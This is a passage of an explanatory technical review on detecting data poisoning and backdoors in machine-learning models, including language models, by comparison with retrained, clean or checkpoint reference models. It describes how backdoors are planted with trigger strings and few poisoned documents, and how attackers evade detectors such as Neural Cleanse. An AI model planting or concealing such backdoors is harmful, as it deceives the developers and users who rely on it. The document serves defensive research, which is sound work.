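# Detecting poisoned or backdoored training data by comparison with reference models

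## What is compared with what, and what counts as detection

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as they want. The best-known form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a pattern, phrase or topic. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

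Few real cases of poisoning are on record. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took down in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day. All three systems kept learning from outside input after their release.

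Some defences compare the suspect model with a reference model, such as the same model retrained without the doubtful data, a clean model trained separately, or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved earlier in training). If the two differ in a way that poisoning would explain, the defender has reason to investigate further. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences count, because two training runs without poisoned data also produce different models.

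### Two backdoors, and other kinds of poison

In the standard image example, *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues took training photographs of traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs, and changed the label to "speed limit". The resulting detector was about as accurate on clean images as a normal one, but it misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.

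In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

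The stop signs had false labels, which a careful human checker could catch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct and the harm comes from the content of the examples. Sometimes the attacker can't choose the labels. NIST gives the example of malware-scanning platforms, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels.

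Poison also differs in its aim. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), calls poison "indiscriminate" if it raises a model's error rate on inputs in general, and "targeted" if it makes the model fail on a few particular inputs. A backdoor falls between the two, because it can make the model fail on any input, but only if the input contains the trigger. Indiscriminate damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch. Reference models matter most for targeted poison and backdoors, which leave those figures looking normal.

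### The effect of a set of examples

Behind these comparisons stands a counterfactual: how would the model have behaved if the suspect examples had not been there? Call the full training set *D*, the suspect part of it *S*, and some measurable behaviour *B*, for instance the share of stop signs that a classifier misreads. The counterfactual effect of *S* on *B* is

$$\mathbb{E}[B \text{ after training on } D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[B \text{ after training on } D \text{ without } S]$$

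where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call this difference of averages the "mean influence" of the data; methods that estimate it without retraining need a stricter specification.

The average accounts for the fact that training is partly random. A run normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

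An invented example shows how much variation between training runs can matter. A defender suspects that a batch of data makes a classifier misread stop signs slightly more often, and trains five models with the batch and five without it. The error rates are 12, 19, 9, 16 and 14 per cent with the batch, and 10, 15, 7, 13 and 5 per cent without it. The averages are 14 and 10, so the estimated effect is 4 points. A defender who trained only one model of each kind might have got 9 per cent with the batch and 15 without it, and concluded that the batch prevents errors. Even five runs of each kind are too few to settle whether the batch causes errors, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 32 runs of each kind.

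Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed single images from small training sets, retrained repeatedly, and tested whether the change in the model's loss could be distinguished from random variation between training runs. The average p-value was 0.331 with 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 with 500 photographs, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Random starting weights caused more of this variation than the order of the examples did. When every run started from the same weights, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. These tests removed only one clean image at a time, and a few hundred examples that all change the model in the same way should be far easier to detect.

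A single pair of runs would reveal a backdoor that raises an error rate from 1% to 90%, provided the defender measures the right *B*. Khaddaj and colleagues define a backdoor attack as one in which the trigger works and performance on clean inputs barely changes. The attacker therefore designs the counterfactual effect to be huge on inputs with the trigger and close to zero on all others. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure the effect only on clean inputs, where it may well be smaller than the seed noise. Much of the work in this field looks for another quantity, in the weights, the internal activations or the loss on particular examples, that a backdoor shifts even when the trigger is absent.

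The choice of *S* can also mislead. Souly and colleagues planted working backdoors with 250 poisoned documents and with 500. Suppose a defender facing the 500 happens to choose an *S* that contains only half of them, and retrains without it. The backdoor survives because the remaining 250 are enough to plant it. The measured effect of the removed 250 is therefore small, even though they could have planted the backdoor on their own.

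*MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes how a *new* model would behave on average after retraining from how one *specific* trained model would have changed. The defender of a deployed system usually cares about the specific model. Averages can also hide differences between models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that removing some training examples hardly changes the mean outcome but greatly widens the spread between runs. A backdoor learned under only some seeds would have a modest average effect but still be fully present in a model trained with one of those seeds.

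### What can serve as the reference

Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate clean dataset, control of the training procedure, and the model's weights. The kinds of reference model differ mainly in which of these they require.

| Reference | Suspect training data | Training recipe | Weights | What the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy retrained without the suspect data | needed | needed | not needed if outputs are available | the data that remain |
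| Separately trained clean model | not needed | usually needed | depends on the method | a clean dataset, or models known to be clean |
| Earlier checkpoint | not needed | not needed | often needed, for both models | the checkpoint |
| Second model that scores examples | needed | not needed | only the second model's | often a small clean set |

Comparison with a retrained copy comes closest to the definition of the counterfactual effect. The idea goes back at least to early work on spam filters, where a method described by NIST adds one example at a time and discards it if accuracy drops. This requires a great deal of retraining, and the defender needs some way to guess which data to leave out.

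Training separate clean models makes it possible to measure how much clean models normally differ, rather than guess, but it requires a clean dataset. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) considers a consumer-protection authority that orders a model from a training service and supplies both the dataset and the training recipe. The authority trains its own pool of clean models, varying only the random seeds, along with some deliberately poisoned models. It flags the suspect model if its median distance to the clean models exceeds a threshold. The pool had fewer than 30 models, whereas some earlier detectors needed over 1,000. The authority can choose a clean dataset, but a developer who trains on text from the public web has no clean equivalent, at least not for all of it.

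An earlier checkpoint is the easiest reference model for a defender to obtain. Someone who has fine-tuned a model, that is, trained an existing model further on new data, can compare the result with the starting point to see what changed, a practice known as model diffing. But if the poison was introduced before the checkpoint, both models contain the backdoor, so it won't show up as a difference. This is a real risk because people often fine-tune models they downloaded from sources they can't vouch for.

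The second model in the table's last row can be a small model trained on a few trusted examples, and it need not resemble the suspect model. The defender runs each training example through it and looks for odd scores, possibly before training the main model.

### Who the attacker is

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will but does not control the training. This data contributor might publish web pages that a developer later collects, or write fine-tuning examples as a contractor. The defender still runs the training, so every reference in the table is at least possible to obtain.

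The defender is worse off when the attacker trains the model. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) studies clients who send a dataset to a cloud provider and get a model back. Filtering the client's dataset doesn't help, because that dataset may already be clean and the client cannot know what the provider trained on. The provider can also tamper with the training procedure. Jia and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate on the backdoored data was enough to evade Neural Cleanse, a widely studied detector that tries to reconstruct triggers. The attacker can also write the backdoor directly into the weights or the architecture without poisoning any data. Then there is no *S* to remove, the counterfactual effect of the data is undefined, and the defender can only compare whole models.

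Jia and colleagues get reference models by duplicating part of the training. The client splits training into short stretches and gives some of them to several providers, who all start from the same checkpoint. Honest providers should return similar models, so a model from a provider that is also training in a backdoor should differ noticeably from the others. Data order and hardware noise also push honest runs apart, so the stretches have to be short enough to limit this drift. The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude.

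### Three questions in one

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean deciding whether a model has one, finding the training examples that caused it, or recovering the trigger. NIST treats these as separate kinds of defence, and a method can succeed at one while failing completely at another.

The 100 documents in the failed attack by Souly and colleagues were poisoned, but the models trained on them had no working backdoor. A perfect search of the data would therefore have flagged the documents even though a perfect test of the models would have found no backdoor. Correctly identifying a model as backdoored also does not help its owner find the 250 documents to delete. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, describes contests in which teams had to sort finished models into clean and backdoored.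 The programme initially excluded the search for poisoned data because organisations often acquire models without seeing the training data.

A model can have a trigger even if nobody attacked it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary image classifier label it "tennis ball" because of how the standard ImageNet training pictures look. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans and report that they complicate defence. Here, using a reference model has an advantage over inspecting the suspect model alone, because a clean model trained on the same pictures should have the same weakness, suggesting that it comes from the pictures rather than an attacker.

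Still, answering one question can help answer another. For example, a defender who has recovered the trigger can then measure *B* on triggered inputs, where the effect is large, and can much more easily trace the effect back to particular examples.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors give each item a score, and the defender flags everything above a threshold. The items may be training examples or whole models, so a detection rate means little unless you know which. Suppose a detector gives four poisoned training documents scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

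| Flag scores above | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Berta and colleagues choose the threshold with the largest gap between the two, which here is 0.55. That rule gives the two rates equal weight, which is hard to defend when poison is rare, because even a low false positive rate can then produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

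AUROC (often just AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The nine documents form 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, and the poisoned document scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. In the contests that Reese and colleagues describe, one detector that uses only weight statistics reached 0.99 on one set of malware-detection models and 0.72 on a later set, so a single AUROC is weak evidence of how a method will do elsewhere.

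AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks items, so it also misses some failures. A detector can rank items well overall and still have no threshold that catches much poison at a tolerable false positive rate. It can also give a few items confident but wrong scores. For that reason, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both AUROC and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

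The attack success rate, by contrast, measures how well the attack works, as the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To check the backdoor's precision, they also measured how often the model stays in English without the trigger and how often it does so when the prompt contains a similar but wrong trigger. If a backdoor does well on all three measures, a defender who guesses the wrong trigger will see almost no sign of it.

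## Experiments that retrain the model without the suspect data

### One message at a time

Spam filters are easy to retrain, so they were a natural first subject for these experiments. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008) showed how to poison SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled mail how strongly each word suggests spam. In the paper's dictionary attack, someone sends emails containing much of the English vocabulary. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

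Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains the filter with and without each incoming email:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail, half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the email under test.
3. Count how many more validation messages the filter misclassifies when it has trained on the extra email.
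4. Do this five times with fresh samples and average the results.
5. Keep the email out of the real training set if the average damage is too large.

The small training set makes any harm from a single email easy to see. An email added to 20 others makes up about 5% of the data, while one among 10,000 would hardly change the filter.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between these two numbers would separate all the attack emails from the ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, however, and the margin is not wide: the worst ordinary spam did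 about two thirds as much damage as the mildest attack email. Zero false alarms in 120 messages is also compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 2.5%.

RONI failed against the focused attack, which tries to block a specific email that the victim has yet to receive. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from arriving might send spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, 300 such messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. RONI could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam because it measures damage only on a validation set of mail that the victim already has. That set does not include the rival's bid, and few of its messages contain the words the attacker used.

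The retraining works here, but the defender is measuring the wrong behaviour *B*, as with a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. An attacker who knows about RONI can pick any target outside the validation set.

### Many random subsets

Testing examples one at a time can also fail with neural networks, because the effect of removing one may be too small to measure. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, put 50 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained models on random parts of the data and recorded how confidently each model assigned the attacker's label to a test image containing the trigger. Discarding up to half of the training set did not change that confidence, so removing one image from the full set would not measurably change it, even if the image were poisoned.

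The effect has to appear somewhere, because a model trained on almost nothing has no backdoor. In this experiment it appeared in subsets that held between 10% and 50% of the data. Lin and colleagues therefore define the *average marginal effect* of an example *n* as the average change it makes when added to random subsets of many different sizes:

$$\mathrm{AME}_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S' \cup \{n\}) - U(S')\,\big]$$

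Here $S'$ is a random subset of the training set that does not contain *n*, and $U$ is the behaviour under study, such as the model's score for the attacker's label on one triggered image.

Estimating each example's effect separately would take too many training runs, so Lin and colleagues use every run to estimate all the effects at once. For each run, they pick an inclusion rate at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, keep each example with that probability, train a model and record its score. After a few thousand runs, each example has been present in many of the training sets and absent from many others. They then use LASSO regression to find the per-example effects that best account for the scores. LASSO sets most effects to exactly zero, which suits cases where only a few examples matter. If *k* out of *N* examples matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* log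 *N*.

With 50,000 examples, some clean ones will look poisoned by chance. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues give each example a decoy, a made-up variable that follows the same random process as the example's presence or absence but has no effect on what goes into the training set. They flag an example only if its score exceeds its decoy's by more than any decoy's score exceeds its example's. In the attack with 50 images, this raised precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) from 88.3% to 96.9% but lowered recall (the true positive rate) from 60.9% to 54.4%.

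| Data | Poisoned items | Training of each model | Models, approx. | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | from scratch | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | short fine-tuning | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | from scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 of 3,578 writers | from scratch | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
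| ImageNet (photographs) | 5 of 5,025 web sources | short fine-tuning | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon book reviews | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviewers | short fine-tuning | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

For the rows with short fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues continued training the finished, backdoored model on each subset, which cut the time for a CIFAR-10 run from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. Fine-tuning has to remove the existing backdoor, and this requires much smaller subsets because a few remaining poisoned images are enough to preserve it.

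The precision is impressive, but Lin and colleagues had two advantages that a real defender may lack. They knew how many items they had poisoned and used that number to decide how many models to train. They also started from a triggered input that the model had already got wrong. $U$ can't be measured without such an input, so the method can only trace an attack that someone has already noticed.

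When the defender has a triggered input, tracing can separate the images behind one backdoor from those behind another. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in one dataset, each with 20 images and a different trigger. For each misclassified test image, their method identified the images behind that backdoor with precision of 96% to 97% and recall of 66% to 90%. SCAn, a detector that looks for outliers in a model's internal activations, put nearly all the poisoned images into one group along with many clean ones.

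The same design can also be used to find suspicious contributors. Lin and colleagues sorted 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups, then searched first for suspicious groups and next for suspicious reviewers within them. After training about 1,500 models, they had found 60% of the poison at close to 100% precision, while a search without groups had found none. Developers who buy data from many suppliers, or collect it from many websites, could group it in the same way.

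### Predicting a model from the list of its training data

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked a more general question. Given only a list of the examples in a training set, can a simple formula predict what the trained model will do? For a chosen image *x*, their formula simply adds up one number per training example:

$$\hat f_x(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

The left side is the predicted output on *x* of a model trained on the subset $S'$. The output here is the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is how much training example *i* contributes to the margin on *x*. A formula of this kind is called a *datamodel*.

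To fit the coefficients, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They reused these networks for every choice of *x*, so they could fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. Such a high correlation is surprising for a linear model, because neural network training is far from linear. However, it was measured on subsets of the same size as those used for fitting, and this restriction matters a good deal for backdoors.

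Ilyas and colleagues then used the coefficients to choose which images to remove. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the set, turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Changing the labels of 35 chosen images had the same effect. Nobody had poisoned this dataset, so it is quite ordinary for a prediction to depend on a hundred or so training images, and a defender who finds this needs further evidence before calling it an attack.

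### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels to build a detector that does not need a triggered input to start from. Poisoned training images contain the trigger, so they can stand in for the triggered inputs that the defender lacks. Models trained without a given poisoned image give it the attacker's label more confidently the more of the other poisoned images they trained on. The datamodel coefficients measure this effect of the poisoned images on one another.

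Clean images support one another too. Pictures of a rare dog breed help a model recognise other pictures of the breed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing in the data itself separates a trigger from a natural feature, so a detector has to make some assumption. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly *k* other images with that feature are in the training set. The strength at *k* is the gain from one more:

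$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The assumption compares the trigger with all other features that occur in the same number of images. Khaddaj and colleagues support it by noting that a model trained without poison does badly on triggered images, while one trained on all the poison does well. The value of $g_\phi$ must therefore rise steeply somewhere between no poisoned images and all of them.

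The detector looks for the group of images that most increase one another's margins. For each member of a candidate group, it takes the average effect of the group's images on that member's margin and subtracts the average effect of the images outside the group. The group's score is the sum of these differences over its members. Finding the best group exactly is infeasible for a dataset of this size, so the search starts from a random group and repeatedly makes the swap between a member and an outsider that raises the score most, until no swap raises it. Khaddaj and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 images to 5,120. An image's final score depends on how often it ended up in the resulting groups, with small groups counting for more.

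They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, training 100,000 small networks for each, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. Four attacks used false labels and four used clean labels. In two of the clean-label attacks, they first distorted the images to make the real content harder to learn from, so that a network would rely on the trigger instead. They then scored the images, deleted the highest-scoring 10% (20% for one attack), retrained, and measured the attack success rate.

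They also ran several rival defences. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers in a network's internal activations. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) assumes that poisoned images do not help a model classify clean ones. In the table, A and B are different triggers.

| Attack | Share poisoned | AUROC of the detector | Success, no defence | After Spectral Signatures | After ISPL | After strongest-feature search |
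|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, A | 1.5% | 0.943 | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False labels, A | 5% | 0.923 | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False labels, B | 1.5% | 0.744 | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False labels, B | 5% | 0.802 | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean labels, distorted | 1.5% | 0.934 | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean labels, distorted | 5% | 0.932 | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
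| Clean labels, undistorted | 5% | 0.911 | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean labels, undistorted | 10% | 0.955 | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The strongest-feature search brought the success rate of every attack below 4%. ISPL did slightly better against six of the eight attacks and preserved more accuracy on clean images in all eight. It did worse on the other two, the undistorted clean-label attacks, where its assumption fails because a correctly labelled cat image with a small trigger still helps a network learn to recognise cats. The case for the strongest-feature search, which needs much more computation, therefore rests on those two attacks.

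The defence also deletes many clean images. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, or 750 images, it deletes 5,000, so at least 85% of the deleted images are clean. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the eight attacks. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a safe model, but the deletions are much less useful for finding which supplier sent the poison than the method of Lin and colleagues, who started from a known bad prediction.

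With trigger B and 1.5% poison, the attack success rate dropped to 1.2% even though the detector's AUROC was only 0.744, meaning it ranked many poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones. This attack had worked only half the time before any data was removed, so deleting part of the poison was probably enough to disable it.

### When more poison changes nothing

Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues checked their assumption using the true poison labels, which no defender would have. They estimated the trigger's strength at every training image and measured how well the estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.97 or higher for seven of the eight attacks. For trigger A with 5% poison it was 0.609, not far above chance, even though this was one of the most effective attacks in the table.

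This happened because the backdoor was already at full strength in almost all of the subsets. Five per cent of 50,000 images is 2,500, so a random half of the dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, and almost all of the 100,000 subsets would have held between 1,150 and 1,350. When Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the margin on triggered images against the number of poisoned images in the training set, the line was flat, so the measured strength of the trigger was essentially zero. They then repeated the experiment with subsets of 30%, which hold about 750 poisoned images. The margin now rose with each added poisoned image, and the AUROC increased to 0.993. The detector's result for this attack in the table also comes from the 30% subsets.

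The argument for the assumption guarantees only that $g_\phi$ rises steeply somewhere between 0 and 2,500 poisoned images. The detector measures the slope at a single point, set by the subset size, and the steep part may lie elsewhere.

Leave-one-out tests retrain the model without one example, so they measure that example's effect while all the other poison remains. With 2,500 poisoned images, they compare a model trained on all of them with one trained on 2,499. This comparison falls even further along the flat part of the curve, so each image would appear to have no effect. Adding up these effects would suggest that the whole batch has none, although deleting the batch would remove a backdoor that works 96% of the time. The more redundant poison an attacker supplies, the smaller each example's measured effect becomes, so a leave-one-out effect near zero doesn't show that an example is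 clean. RONI largely avoids this problem because it adds each email to a sample too small to contain much other poison.

Smaller subsets help only up to a point. Lin and colleagues found that subsets containing 20% of the training data worked well when CIFAR-10 had 50 poisoned images but poorly when it had 20, probably because subsets that small rarely contained enough poison to plant the backdoor. The best size thus depends on how much poison there is, which the defender doesn't know, so mixing sizes is safer. With the same number of models on the handwriting data, Lin and colleagues found 78.9% of the poisoned writers using mixed sizes and 7.8% when every subset was about half of the data. The drawback is that many training runs are spent on uninformative subset sizes.

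### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where diluting poisoned data with clean data makes a backdoor appear. Unlike saturation, these cases contradict the intuition that dilution should weaken the poison or make no difference.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data would make a small classifier of handwritten digits misread kinds of digit that the attacker had never poisoned. The poisoned digits carried a white patch and a false label. With 500 poisoned digits, the patch misled the classifier on the other kinds 9.8% of the time. After 9,000 clean digits with correct labels were added, it did so 60.5% of the time.

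They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model on 30,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. The model never did so when the examples were all clean or all poisoned, but it answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of them were poisoned.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the trigger and a certain kind of task, so a model trained on poison alone can link the new behaviour to either, and tends to link it to the task. If the training data also includes clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none, which fits this explanation.

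This means that a defender who trains on a suspect batch alone may find no problem even when the batch is dangerous in the full training set. Retraining on the full set without the batch would still expose it, since the backdoor needs the poison. But in the German experiment the backdoor also needs the clean examples, so removing those and retraining would eliminate it too. A method that assigns responsibility by retraining will therefore attribute part of the backdoor to harmless data, which is causally correct but a poor basis for accusing anyone.

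It is unclear how common such interactions are. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on poison they had made themselves, and did no pretraining. The smaller model, Gemma, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once there was enough poison. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data made little difference. Still, one clear counterexample rules out treating a dataset's effect as the sum of fixed effects of its parts.

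### Retraining language models

The experiments with hundreds of thousands of models used networks that train in under a minute. Language models take far longer. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly use retraining to check methods of data attribution that need less computation, which score each training example by its effect on some behaviour. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes, researchers usually justify improvements to these methods by showing that the scores agree with the results of retraining.

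*LoRIF* (2026) reports a careful leave-one-out experiment on a training set of 1,024 text sequences. The researchers removed 50 of the sequences, one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared starting weights and example order, and removing a sequence left a gap in its batch without shifting later sequences. This pairing removes much of the random variation that had hidden single-image effects in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would take more than 51,000 runs, even though the training set is tiny for a language model.

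A check that takes less compute is to remove data in bulk. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), the researchers used 100 versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each fine-tuned on a different random half of a text collection. A good attribution method should predict which halves lead to a higher loss on a given passage. This is usually measured by the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. The researchers also removed the 50 to 300 blocks of text that a method ranked highest, retrained, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random blocks. This control is essential because losing any data can make a model worse.

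However, retraining on random halves of the data is a questionable test for backdoors. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment, the trigger showed no measurable strength on such subsets. If a language model's backdoor is saturated in the same way, the retrained models will hardly differ on triggered inputs, and an attribution method could do well on the test overall while being useless for finding the poison. Removing whole groups of top-ranked examples is more informative, provided the groups are large enough that too little poison remains to keep the backdoor working.

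*GRASP* (2026) predicts the effect of a whole subset of training examples, so one example's contribution can depend on which others are present. The usual practice of scoring each example separately assumes that contributions are independent. Measuring the true effect of many subsets would require a separate training run for each, which *GRASP* calls prohibitive, so it too relies on a predictor that takes less compute.

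Fine-tuning takes less computing than pretraining, so researchers have been able to retrain larger models. *Daunce* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems, then removed the most influential problems in stages and fine-tuned again. The researchers counted how many test questions the model could no longer answer, averaged over three seeds. They did not remove a separate set of examples for each test question, which would have been a fuller test, because they judged that it would take too much computing.

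The experiment in *DATE-LM* (2025) more closely resembles poisoning because the training data contained unsafe examples. In one test setting, removing the 30 examples that an attribution method ranked highest and retraining made the model safer than removing 30 chosen by Wildguard, a classifier that screens text for harmful content. This suggests that measuring an example's effect on a model can reveal harm that screening its text misses, though the comparison covers only one classifier.

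*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) retrains poisoned text-summarization models after a detector has picked out the poisoned examples. A model retrained from scratch without those examples sets the upper bound on how well any repair can work. An alternative that requires less computation splits the training data into ten shards and trains one model on each, so that only the models whose shards contained poison need retraining. Both methods depend on the detector having found the poison.

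*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings and uses it only to validate a faster measure. *STRIDE* (2026) keeps the random-subset design but, instead of retraining models, trains 1,000 small add-on modules for a single fixed model on overlapping subsets. The researchers tested the method on a model with half a billion parameters whose training data contained between 22 and 68 leaked test problems, each copied 100 times, to see whether it could trace the model's answers back to the leaked copies.

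## Experiments that estimate the effect of removal without retraining

Most attribution methods for large models use an already trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fitted model. It replaces removal with a slight increase in the weight of one training example, a change small enough that calculus can predict its effect.

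### Letting one example count slightly more

Training ideally finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model does on example *i*. At that minimum, the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero. Now let example *k* count $1+\varepsilon$ times. Its gradient grows, the sum is no longer zero, and the weights have to shift by some $\Delta\theta$ to restore the balance. For small $\varepsilon$,

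$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. This shift changes the behaviour *B* by about $\nabla B^\top \Delta\theta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of example *k* on *B*:

$$I_k = -\,\nabla B^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k$$

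Deleting the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, so the predicted effect of deletion is $-I_k$.

The loss gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ describes how strongly example $k$ affects the weights in a training step, and in which direction. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. This makes backdoors harder to find, because a model with a working backdoor usually fits the poisoned examples well.

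The inverse Hessian converts an example's pull on the weights into a change in the weights. This change is small in directions where many other examples constrain the weights, because the loss curves steeply there, and large in directions that few examples constrain. The behaviour gradient $\nabla B$ then picks out the part of that change that affects *B*.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which rarely happens exactly in deep networks, and that a change of $-1$ is small. The Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, so practical versions of the formula approximate it. EK-FAC, which several experiments below use, approximates it with separate blocks for each layer that a computer can invert.

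### Why the estimate comes out too small

A made-up regression shows what goes wrong when a weight change of $-1$ is not small. The model is a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$. Four clean points lie at $x=1$, $y=1$, and an attacker adds a fifth at $x=2$, $y=-2$. The fitted slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 0/8 = 0$. Removing the attacker's point and refitting raises the slope to $4/4 = 1$.

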